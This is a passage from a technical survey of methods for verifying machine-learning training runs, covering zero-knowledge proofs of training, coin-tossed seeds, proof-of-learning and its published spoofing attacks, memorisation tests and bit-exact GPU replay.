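zkDL reaches its speed partly by proving many steps together. The prover has already committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, so each matrix product between them is a separate claim, and the order in which training computed the products no longer matters. The prover stacks N products of the same shape into a three-dimensional table and proves them all with one sum-check, which needs only log N additional rounds. For 1,000 steps of an eight-layer network, this means 13 more rounds in place of 8,000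 separate proofs. The combined circuit is also much shallower than the training run, and shallow circuits are one of the defences that Khovratovich and colleagues proposed against their attack.

But Sun and colleagues' proof grows with the length of the training run. Its commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data, so a million steps would need about a thousand times as much commitment data as one step. The prover also has to keep the intermediate values of every step in a stack until it has proved them, whereas Kaizen can move on after each step.

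### Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters

For language models, researchers have so far proved kinds of training that take less computation. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; also titled *VeriLoRA*) proves steps of LoRA, a method for adapting a finished model to a new task. LoRA freezes the model's weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 have about 65,000 entries in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original.

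This reduces the proof of the weight update much more than the rest. The program still has to run each example forward through all the frozen layers and pass the gradient back through them to compute the changes to the thin matrices. Liao and colleagues prove all three phases on a single 80-gigabyte GPU by working through the layers one at a time. For six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step on one training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking took less than four seconds.

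zkLoRA outputs a set of proofs for all the steps and does not use recursion to combine them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the largest model, OPT-13B, on 10,000 examples, one per step. At the reported rates, proving the run would take 93 days, unless the developer can reuse part of the commitments from step to step. The commitments would fill 2.3 terabytes, and the client would need more than ten hours to check the proofs.

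The published protocol also does not prove the step in which the program draws a batch from the training data. In the running example, the developer could run correct gradient steps on other data unless the client also required a proof that each example came from the committed dataset D.

### Proving the result instead of the run

All these systems require more work with every training step. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues avoid this by proving that the final weights are close to the best possible weights for the data, not how the developer reached them.

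Their method applies to *strongly convex* problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point w\*. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)·‖w‖², which makes the slope grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from the lowest point. A small slope therefore means a short distance:

> ‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖gradient of the loss at w‖ / λ

For a model with one weight, the loss ½(w − 3)² + ½w², and λ = 1, the slope of the loss at w is 2w − 3. A developer who delivers w = 1.6 can show that the slope there is 0.2, so the optimum is at most 0.2/λ = 0.2 away. The true optimum is 1.5, which is 0.1 away, but neither party has to calculate it. The proof includes a lower and an upper limit for every value, so rounding errors can make the bound looser but not false.

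The amount of computation to prove does not depend on the number of training steps, and the developer can train in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on any hardware. Tan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with two simple kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines. Their circuits that used yes-or-no values were up to 246 times smaller than the circuits for proving the whole run, and their circuits that used field arithmetic were up to 5 times smaller.

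Researchers have rewritten some neural networks as convex problems, and Tan and colleagues suggest extending the method to these networks. But the loss of an ordinary language model is non-convex, with many low points and flat regions, so a small slope would not show that WT lies near any particular optimum. Developers also usually stop training before the slope reaches zero.

For language models, a proof can certify a test score, as zkLLMPoT does, instead of the distance to an optimum. Liang and colleagues report that proving the main operations for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They measured these operations on synthetic numbers and estimated some of the times for larger and smaller models by interpolation. The times exclude the one-off commitment to the weights, which takes 124 to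 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

A developer can use the same method to prove that WT has a lower loss than W0 on the auditor's text. The difference can be large enough to measure. Liang and colleagues cite a model whose loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after further training on that subject. From a drop like this, the client could tell that someone had adapted the model to biomedicine, but not who did it or how.

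### When to ask for the process and when for the outcome

If a client wants a model that performs a task, and can describe that task as a test, a proof of outcome is the better choice. A proof of training would be valid even if the model were poor, because the developer can run R correctly with a recipe that may not suit the data. A proof of outcome also lets the developer keep the recipe secret, or change the learning rate halfway through when training becomes unstable. The developer can train on ordinary GPUs too, as long as the integer copy of the weights used in the proof scores well enough.

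Some requirements concern how the weights were produced, so testing the final weights can't show whether they were met. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by adding random noise to the gradient at each step. A run without noise could in principle end in exactly the same weights, so the guarantee depends on the procedure and can't be verified from WT alone. Proving that a run was differentially private is slow even for small models. Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters.

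A client may also forbid the developer from training on certain data. An auditor can use zkLLMPoT to measure the model's loss on a forbidden text, and an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised it. But a normal loss does not show that the text was absent from training, because models do not memorise everything they learn from. With a proof of training, the developer can commit to D, prove that training on D produced WT, and prove that the text is not in D.

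Ownership disputes also call for proof of the training process. Garg and colleagues give the example of a company accused of stealing its model. A thief who copied only the final weights would lack the dataset and intermediate weights needed for a proof of training.

The same commitments can support both kinds of proof. In ZKAudit, the developer first proves the training run, and auditors can later ask for any function of the committed data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works or a test for hidden censorship in a recommender system. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Both models are far smaller than current language models.

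### Who chose the data

A developer can run every step honestly on data that someone has manipulated, and the proof will still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as a limitation of ZKAudit. A client that supplied the training data D only has to trust how it collected that data, but if the developer supplied D, the client needs separate evidence of where the examples came from.

Balan and colleagues describe how this evidence could work for photographs. Some cameras sign each picture together with the time and place, and the developer could prove that every image in D has a valid signature. But developers usually crop and resize images before training, after which the signatures no longer match. The developer would also have to prove that each training image results from a permitted edit of a signed original, and link that proof to the commitment cD. When Balan and colleagues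 surveyed the field in 2025, they found no system that connected all the stages from raw data to a model's answers.

Signatures would confirm only that the images are authentic. A developer could still bias the model through its choice of authentic images, for instance by leaving out most pictures of one group of people. To prevent this, the agreement would have to state how the developer may select images, and the developer would have to prove that it complied.

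### Who chose the seed

A developer that can choose the seed s can train many models with different seeds and submit the one it likes best, and the proof will still be valid. Tan and colleagues tested this by training one reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in the seed. They counted a prediction as confident if the model gave a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55. By choosing among the 1,000 seeds, a developer could push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions towards the opposite answer. A lender, for example, could look for a seed that makes the model reject a particular applicant. In 2022 Goldwasser and other researchers showed that a developer can plant a flaw in a model through the random choices alone.

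The two parties can prevent this by tossing coins together:

1. The developer commits to R, D and, unless the seed determines them, the starting weights W0.
2. The developer picks a secret random number, say 1011 in binary, and sends a commitment to it.
3. The client picks its own random number, say 0110, and sends it openly.
4. The developer opens its commitment, and both combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The seed is 1101.

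Because the commitment is binding and hiding, the developer cannot change its number after seeing the client's, and the client must choose without knowing the developer's. As long as one of them chose at random, every seed is equally likely. Real seeds would have at least 128 bits, so that nobody could prepare for all of them. The developer must fix the dataset before the seed is chosen, since otherwise it could look for a dataset that gives the result it wants with that seed.

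The developer still has one advantage, because it learns the seed before the client does. If it dislikes the seed, it can refuse to open its commitment, or start training and later claim that a disk failed. Every restart with a new seed gives it another model to choose from. The agreement should therefore allow only one coin toss for each committed dataset, require the developer to resume an interrupted run with the same seed, and treat a refusal to open the commitment as a breach.

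Coin tossing also becomes impractical when a model has many users, because the developer cannot retrain it for each of them. If the developer derived the seed by hashing the commitment cD, it could commit to the same data repeatedly, with a new random number in each commitment, until the hash produced a seed it liked. ZKAudit instead takes the seed from a public source of random numbers whose publication times are verified. The developer publishes its commitments first and uses a number published later, so all the users can check the order, provided they trust the source.

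## Proof-of-learning and how it was spoofed

Cryptographic proofs of training have so far covered only small networks or short runs, because proving a step takes much longer than computing it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a kind of record that requires much less computation. The trainer keeps a log while training on its usual hardware, and a verifier later repeats selected stretches of the run and compares the results with the log. The log is meant to show who did the computation needed to train a model, which is a narrower goal than showing that R(D, W0, s) = WT.

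Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. If someone steals a company's model and claims to have trained it, a court could ask both parties for their logs. A company that spreads its training over computers it doesn't control could also check that each one did its share of the work.

In both cases, the scheme promises something about cost. Write C_V for the expected cost of checking a log, C_T for the cost of honest training, and C_A for the cost of forging a log by any other method. The requirement is

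> C_V ≤ C_T ≤ C_A

A forger who does as much work as an honest trainer does not violate this condition, because stealing the weights saved no work. The condition is a sensible goal for disputes over theft, but it helps the client in the running example less, because a developer that wants to hide its use of forbidden data may be willing to do more work than training requires to produce a log that conceals it.

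### What the trainer records

For a run of T steps, the log contains:

- the weights after every k steps (the checkpoints)
- the list of training examples in each batch, in order
- a signature of the data in each batch, which serves as a commitment
- the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the run, such as the learning rate and the optimiser

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore cannot copy the log and claim to have had it first. The trainer can keep the training data private until a dispute arises, then hand over the examples for the stretches the verifier selects, and the verifier compares them with the signatures. None of this changes the training, and developers usually save checkpoints anyway to resume an interrupted run.

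### How the verifier checks the log

1. The verifier examines the starting weights W0. They must either look like random numbers from the distribution that the trainer names, or come with a log of their own.
2. It measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch (one pass through the training data), it selects the Q pairs that lie furthest apart.
3. For each selected pair, it loads the first checkpoint and repeats the k training steps with the logged data and settings.
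4. It accepts the log if its own result always lies within a distance δ, the *tolerance*, of the second checkpoint.

Without the first check, a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. A statistical test detects this, because training quickly changes the distribution of the weights. In the experiments, the test rejected one image classifier after seven training steps on average and another after a single step, when both classifiers were still barely better than guessing.

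Verifiers check the largest updates first to catch a different trick. A thief could join two genuine logs, one that starts from random weights and one that continues from the stolen model. Only the jump between them would be false, so random spot checks would probably miss it. But Jia and colleagues found that this jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and much larger than any real training step. Checking the largest step in each epoch was enough to catch it, while checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

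### Why the check needs a tolerance

Because of GPU rounding noise, a verifier who repeats a training step gets slightly different weights from the trainer's. The next step starts from those different weights, and the difference grows. Jia and colleagues model the noise as a small independent random term in every step. In their model, uncertainty about the path the weights take, measured as entropy, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

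They measured the effect on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each collection has 50,000 training images, and each run took 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). As a reference, they used the distance between two models of the same design trained on the same data, but from different starting weights and with different batches.

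For ResNet-20, repeating a single training step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 95.5%, even with the same starting weights, batches and settings. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

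The verifier therefore has to restart from logged checkpoints, and the tolerance has to satisfy

> largest error of an honest repetition < δ < distance between unrelated models

The noise depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the interval k, so the verifier has to calibrate δ before checking. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training steps. This tolerance is safe for honest trainers, but it is as large as the weight changes it is meant to check.

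The interval k also determines how much storage and computation the scheme needs. The following figures come from the paper's formulas and are for ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, assuming four bytes per weight and one check per epoch (Q = 1).

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Training that the verifier repeats | Data that the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
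| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.8 GB | 26% | practically all |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | all |

With one checkpoint per epoch, the errors of honest repetitions stayed well below the yardstick, so Jia and colleagues concluded that trainers need no extra storage. But each epoch then has only one stretch to select, so the verifier has to repeat the entire training. The verifier can repeat less only if the trainer saves checkpoints more often. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a million-step run would already fill 14 terabytes.

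### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues assume that a forger has the final weights, the architecture and the training data, and may alter the data. The forger does not know the honest trainer's random choices. They distinguish four kinds of forgery:

| Kind of spoof | What the forger produces | Why they expected it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | the honest trainer's own log | noise makes the exact path practically impossible to repeat |
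| Stochastic | a different but valid log that ends in the same weights | finding one should cost at least as much as training |
| Structurally correct | a log with false steps that still passes | false steps tend to be large, so the verifier selects them |
| Distillation-based | a valid log for a slightly different model that performs equally well | the log still needs a legitimate starting point |

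For the stochastic kind, Jia and colleagues considered a forger who works backward from the final weights to a plausible start. Undoing a training step means solving an equation that contains the gradient, and even testing one candidate solution takes as much computation as a training step. The forger could reduce the computation only by taking larger steps, but the errors then rose quickly in tests on a small network for recognising digits. The starting weights this method found for the two larger classifiers also failed the randomness test. They know of no way to prove that working backward always takes at least as much computation as training, so they state it as a conjecture.

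The paper also mentions a weakness in its selection rule. A trainer who knows Q could include Q large, genuine updates in each epoch, and the verifier would then check only those. Jia and colleagues suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, or testing the accuracy of the intermediate models, since very large updates would probably reduce it.

### The first refutation

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could forge logs with less computation than training takes. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues made similar changes, invisible to the eye, to training images so that the images fit a log of invented checkpoints.

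The attack worked because the verifier accepted steps that only roughly matched the log, and because the forger controlled the data the verifier would use to repeat those steps. Zhang and colleagues call control of the data essential to their attack, and write that a verifier who knew the dataset beforehand could easily stop it by checking that nobody had changed the data.

They tested a slower and a faster method on the two classifiers from the original paper and on ResNet-18, trained on ten classes of the larger image collection ImageNet. A forged log had to be long enough to pass and short enough to cost less than honest training. The table gives the lengths, in steps, that met both conditions:

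| Model | Honest run | Slower method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Honest training took 77 minutes for ResNet-20 and almost five hours for ResNet-50. If the time needed to forge a log is proportional to its length, forging the shortest successful logs for ResNet-20 took about a quarter of the honest training time with the slower method and a sixth with the faster one. For ResNet-50, the slower method still took about three quarters of the honest training time.

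The forgeries worked even when the verifier reran every stretch of training in the log. They also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so comparing the two datasets would not reveal which party had altered its images. Forging on the weakest of four GPUs was faster than honest training on the strongest.

### The second refutation

The seven researchers who proposed the original scheme returned to it with one new colleague in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agree with the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues but find the attack weaker than claimed. On CIFAR-100, the attack had used an interval of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the yardstick. It no longer worked when Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor of ten. They argue that the verifier sets these values, so it could have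 prevented the attack by choosing a smaller interval.

This criticism is fair, but the original paper presented one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, as good enough. An interval of 100 steps was already stricter than that, and an interval of 10 requires ten times as much storage as an interval of 100.

The two groups also disagree about how much computation forging takes. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each forged step of the slower method. Fang and colleagues timed the published code, and their figure, with the same number of optimisation rounds, corresponds to about 144 honest training steps per forged step. At that rate, forging 1,000 steps would take longer than the honest run of 78,000 steps, which contradicts the times Zhang and colleagues measured. By either estimate, the faster method takes less computation than training.

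Fang and colleagues then present two attacks of their own, which they tested on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. Neither needs the training data.

The first uses only the tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.008 and, over one stretch, the weights move by (0.003, 0) in the log but by (0, 0.004) in the verifier's repetition. The movements are at right angles, so the repetition does not support the log, but the verifier accepts the stretch because the end points are only 0.005 apart. If every movement in a log is this small, the log will pass whatever the trainer did. In the tests, such logs passed even when the verifier repeated every stretch.

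Forging a stretch this way takes at most one forward pass, while an honest trainer needs about 3k forward passes for the k steps. With k = 10, forgery takes at most about a thirtieth of the computation of honest training, and with k = 100, at most about a three-hundredth. A verifier that lowers δ far enough to reject these logs may also reject honest ones.

The second attack exploits a weakness that the original paper had mentioned. The verifier chooses stretches by the size of the update, which the trainer controls. With Q = 5, the verifier selected only genuine updates. The forger had to compute only as many genuine steps as the verifier would repeat. If the log records every step, that is 5 of the 390 steps in each epoch, or 1.3% of the training. When the forger can predict the selection, any reduction in the verifier's computation reduces the forger's by the same amount.

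### What a proof of security would require

Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can currently prove that this kind of scheme is secure, because a proof would require answering three questions about how neural networks learn.

One concerns noise. They prove that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. There is also a largest tolerance that keeps the acceptance of false steps below a chosen limit. If the smallest tolerance is greater than the largest, no tolerance meets both goals. Calculating either value requires a precise model of the noise, which depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights, and nobody has such a model.

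A second question is whether checking a few steps can show that the rest are valid. To check fewer steps without accepting a false log, the verifier needs a *representative subset*, one that contains at least one false step whenever the log does. The verifier cannot identify such a subset from the size of individual updates, because whether one step's validity implies another's depends on how the two are related. Researchers who study optimisers have long asked which steps of a training run are necessary for its result, and they have no general answer.

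Even if the verifier could repeat every step without noise, a forger who knows the final weights WT might find a valid path to them that is shorter or takes less computation than the honest one. Many paths can lead to the same low point of the loss. Ruling out such a shortcut would require showing that knowing WT never reduces the work of producing a valid path.

Fang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and did not find any. Independent runs of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random choices ended about 71 units apart, although the weights have a length of only about 55, so a forger will not reach the stolen weights by chance. The group also tried every training image on its own, with both an untrained model and a trained one, and none moved the model closer to the target. Inventing new data did not work either, because moving towards the target conflicted with lowering the training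 loss. A specially designed optimiser approached the stolen weights but was still far from them after using as much computation as honest training.

From these failures, Fang and colleagues conclude that no method yet exists for producing valid logs with little computation, and they expect one would come from advances in learning theory. The scheme thus rests on a hardness assumption, as SNARKs do, but far fewer people have tried to break this one. A prover who understands optimisation better than the verifier could break it without anyone noticing, because the prover's log would contain no false step.

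The lack of a proof does not mean that every version is broken. Shortcuts are a concern in an ownership dispute because the trainer can present any recipe, data and starting point. In the running example, the two parties agree on R, D, W0 and s beforehand. Only one path is then valid, apart from rounding noise, so a forger has no other to look for.

### Tighter tolerances and earlier commitments

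Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that tightens as training converges, because honest repetitions differ more early in training than late. They add that a forger could respond by making the later steps smaller.

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of each movement. Write g for the movement in the log and g′ for the verifier's repetition. The verifier accepts only if

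> ‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

In the example above, the limit falls from 0.008 to 0.003, so the rule rejects the distance of 0.005. Geometrically, the rule requires the two movements to be less than 60 degrees apart. It rejected the forgeries of Zhang and colleagues and the group's own logs with tiny steps. It accepted five honest runs whose learning rate was a hundred times smaller than usual, so small steps alone do not cause a rejection.

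This is a clear improvement, although Fang and colleagues leave open whether a forger could get past even the best possible tolerance. The rule also applies only to the stretches of training that the verifier repeats, so it would not stop the second attack if the selection of those stretches were predictable.

Committing to the data helps if it happens early enough. The original log already contains signatures of every batch, which stop the trainer from inventing data during the check. But a forger can alter the images before signing them. The signatures must therefore date from before the forger obtained the final weights, or the verifier must know D from another source. The agreement in the running example meets this condition, so the attack of Zhang and colleagues would fail there. R also fixes the hyperparameters, so the developer has less control over the size of its updates. The verifier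 could still miss a false step that was smaller than the genuine ones, because it would not select that step for checking.

### Random selection

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) relates the problem of selecting which stretches of the log to check to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If the verifier uses a fixed rule for what looks suspicious, a forger can work out what to avoid. Random selection prevents this, provided the verifier draws the stretches after the trainer has committed to the log.

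The success of random selection depends on how much of the log is false. If 385 of the 390 steps in an epoch are false, as in the second attack by Fang and colleagues, checking one step at random finds a false one 99% of the time. Random selection would usually miss a single jump between two honest logs. It can't catch a log of tiny steps by itself, because every false step passes the fixed tolerance.

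### Security against provers who seek profit

Zhao and colleagues combine random selection with a weaker goal, which they call *incentive security*. Their scheme only has to make cheating less profitable than honest training, even if some false logs go undetected. They designed it for a blockchain on which participants earn rewards by training models instead of solving Bitcoin's useless puzzles.

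The protocol computes a random seed for each trainer from the previous block of the blockchain and the trainer's identity. The trainer derives all its random choices from this seed, so a log prepared earlier or copied from another trainer does not match it. After each stage of training, the trainer records a hash of the weights. After the run, the verifier picks α stages at random, receives the weights from before and after each one, and repeats the training in between. The results must match exactly, so a dishonest trainer has no error tolerance to exploit.

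Suppose a trainer computes a fraction ρ of the stages honestly and invents the rest at no cost. Write M for the cost of the full training, B for the reward, and P for the probability of passing the check. A trainer who fails pays a penalty of γB. If no other trainer competes for the reward, the expected profit is

> P·B − (1 − P)·γB − ρM

If the reward is 100, training costs 80 and there is no penalty, an honest trainer earns 20. With one random check, a trainer who skips half the stages passes half the time and earns 50 − 40 = 10 on average. With three checks, a trainer who skips only 10% of the stages passes about 73% of the time and earns less than 1 on average.

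Competition makes cheating more attractive, because a trainer who skips stages finishes sooner and is more likely to win the reward. The verifier then has to check more stages. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of checks needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of epochs, or can stay constant if trainers put down a deposit about as large as the reward. For a run of 200 epochs with one stage per epoch, three checks would repeat 1.5% of the training.

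Requiring an exact match works only if both parties' machines round in the same way. For machines that round differently, Zhao and colleagues propose high-precision arithmetic with a tolerance too small for any useful attack. Making two machines agree to the last bit is a separate problem.

The guarantee also covers only what a trainer can gain by saving computation. A developer could train 199 of 200 stages honestly and, in the last one, substitute weights with a hidden flaw. Three random checks would miss this 98.5% of the time. The substitution would save almost no computation, but the flawed weights may be worth far more to the developer than the reward. Zhao and colleagues cite an intern's attack on the training of a language model at the Chinese company ByteDance to show why the training process needs protection. Their main guarantee doesn't cover people who sabotage a model for reasons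 other than the reward, and they discuss additional measures against such attackers separately.

Verifiers respond to incentives too. If the scheme stops trainers from cheating, checking costs money and never finds anything, so a verifier earns more by approving every log unread. Cheating then becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can make both sides honest in a stable way if verifiers report only "success" or "fail". In their solution, trainers include harmless deviations, called flags, in the stages. Verifiers receive a reward for every flag they find, which requires them to do the checks.

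### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*PoLO* (2025) divides training into shards. The checkpoint at the end of each shard must contain a watermark (a hidden pattern that the verifier can extract) derived from the previous shard. The verifier looks for these watermarks and tests whether the model is accurate enough. *PoLO* argues from its design, not from experimental results, that the earlier attacks no longer apply, because the verifier repeats no training steps and compares no distances.

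Changing the check also changes what the log is evidence for. A correct chain of watermarks suggests that someone embedded them in order, and the accuracy test shows that the model works. Neither check depends on the recipe R or the dataset D. Together they may be enough to decide who owns a model, but a client who ordered a particular training run would learn little from them about whether it took place.

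*SciCheck* (2026), which aims to make training runs in science auditable, still checks training by repeating parts of it, but requires less storage. The trainer commits to all the checkpoints of an epoch with a single Merkle root. The verifier then draws segments to check, and the trainer keeps only those, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints at once. Before any of these checks, a statistical model screens every submission without using checkpoints. This can save work on crude forgeries, but the screen relies on learned patterns of what looks suspicious, and forgers can adapt to those as they did to the rule about the largest updates.

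A log is also of little use if the trainer delivers a different model from the one the log ends with. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this by having the trainer commit to the final checkpoint, then comparing q randomly chosen values from it with those of the delivered model. By the same spot-check formula as before, if each sample has probability p of exposing a difference, a substituted checkpoint escapes detection with probability at most (1 − p)^q, plus a negligible term for the chance that the cryptography is broken. The check gives little protection against a change that few samples would reveal, such as a small edit to an otherwise genuine model.

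## Checking a training run by repeating it

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal than proof-of-learning. A developer should be unable to pass off a false dataset as the data its model was trained on, even if it spends more on the forgery than on the training.

The developer gives the verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints. The developer therefore has to trust the verifier with its trade secrets.

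### What a model remembers

A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

> M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Suppose the transcript places d between checkpoints 7 and 8. If M is 0.02 at checkpoint 7 and 0.2 at checkpoint 8, the model probably trained on d in that segment. M falls again at later checkpoints because the model gradually forgets d.

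The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, in 18 segments of 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment peaked at the checkpoint that followed it. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. A verifier can run the test on 1% of the data and check the data order using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training.

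Invented checkpoints fail the test. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then reported points on a straight line between that checkpoint and a final model. They could choose the points so that the loss curve looked normal, but the jumps in memory were missing. In another experiment, they joined two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint, and the model's memory of the earlier segments ended abruptly at the join.

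A developer could also skip part of the declared data. To detect this, the verifier measures how much M rises over a segment and finds the level below which the lowest 10% of held-out examples fall. Suppose only 2% of the examples in an honest segment fall below that level. If the developer skipped half the segment, the skipped examples behave like held-out ones, and the share becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The general rule is

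> share skipped ≤ (share of the segment below the level) / (share of held-out data below the level)

This gives an upper limit of 60% for the dishonest segment and 20% for the honest one. In tests with 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment missing, the limit consistently separated honest segments from dishonest ones. A high limit does not prove that anything is missing, so the verifier would retrain the segment to find out.

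### Hidden additions

The client in the running example may worry more about data that the developer added to D. The memory test cannot detect it, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% program code from GitHub to a single segment, and the test detected neither addition.

Retraining the segment revealed both additions, since the verifier's weights ended further from the reported ones than rounding noise could explain. The verifier still has to pick a segment that contains extra data. If most segments do, checking a few at random will find one. A large addition to one segment also makes the weights move unusually far, which marks the segment as suspicious. But a modest addition to a few segments goes undetected, and a developer can hide a larger one by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. The researchers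 say that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may need only a small amount of data.

To stop a developer from inventing a dataset that fits existing weights, they derive the seed from the data:

> s = H(H(d1), H(d2), ..., H(da), number chosen by the developer)

Here H is a hash function, and s determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, so a forger cannot design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. But the developer's number has 32 bits, so the developer can still choose from about four billion seeds. A joint coin toss would remove that choice. The rule also fails for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them.

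### Making two GPUs agree to the last bit

An auditor that repeats the whole run would catch even a tiny addition, provided honest results always match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across different types of GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They call the approach optimistic because an auditor repeats the run only if the client becomes suspicious.

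Rounding differences first appear in the last digits of a number. The trainer and the auditor therefore calculate in 64-bit precision and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, which usually removes the difference. The rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the two runs then diverge. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3.

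The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding directions. In this case the trainer logged "down", so the auditor also rounds down to 2. But the auditor must not copy every direction. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor that copied "down" would get 1. So the trainer records a direction only if the value is far enough from its rounded value, and otherwise records "ignore".

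The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | full training on CIFAR-10 | fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Log per step | 91–105 MB | 18–22 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

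These times may understate the slowdown, since Srivastava and colleagues list the delay from higher-precision arithmetic as a further limitation. Storage is the larger problem. The ResNet-50 run took about 78,000 steps, so its log would take up about 7 terabytes. The auditor corrected only about 25 values per step, out of hundreds of millions of log entries, but nobody can tell in advance which entries it will need. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits, the auditor needed no corrections, which suggests that a later version might need much smaller logs.

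The same seed also didn't always produce the same random numbers on different GPUs. With the software library PyTorch, the numbers were identical on all the GPUs tested only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. With one more number, one GPU type gave different values. The researchers generated longer lists in pieces, so an agreement on R and s also has to specify how the lists are split.

A dishonest trainer could misuse the log by choosing either direction wherever a value lies near a boundary. The auditor will follow each choice, so n such values give the trainer 2^n models to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gains the trainer little, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. Runs on different GPUs ended 1.1 units apart, compared with 133 for runs that used the data in a different order. But the differences between GPUs came from ordinary rounding,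 and a deliberate search might produce larger ones. In the published pseudocode, the auditor also follows a recorded direction when its own value is nowhere near a boundary, but it should reject such entries.

### Two providers and a referee

If the auditor and the trainer disagree, someone has to decide who is right without repeating the run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum solved this problem for ordinary programs with *refereed delegation*, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to machine learning in *Verde*. Most of them work for Gensyn, which builds a network for AI computing.

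Suppose the client pays providers A and B to run R for 1,000,000 steps, and they return different weights. Both started from W0, so somewhere a step begins with weights they agree on and ends with weights they dispute. The referee can find it by bisection, asking both for a hash of the weights at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If they first differ after step 637,412, the search begins like this:

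| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Disputed stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | same | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | different | 500,000–750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | same | 625,000–750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | different | 625,000–687,500 |

Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step.

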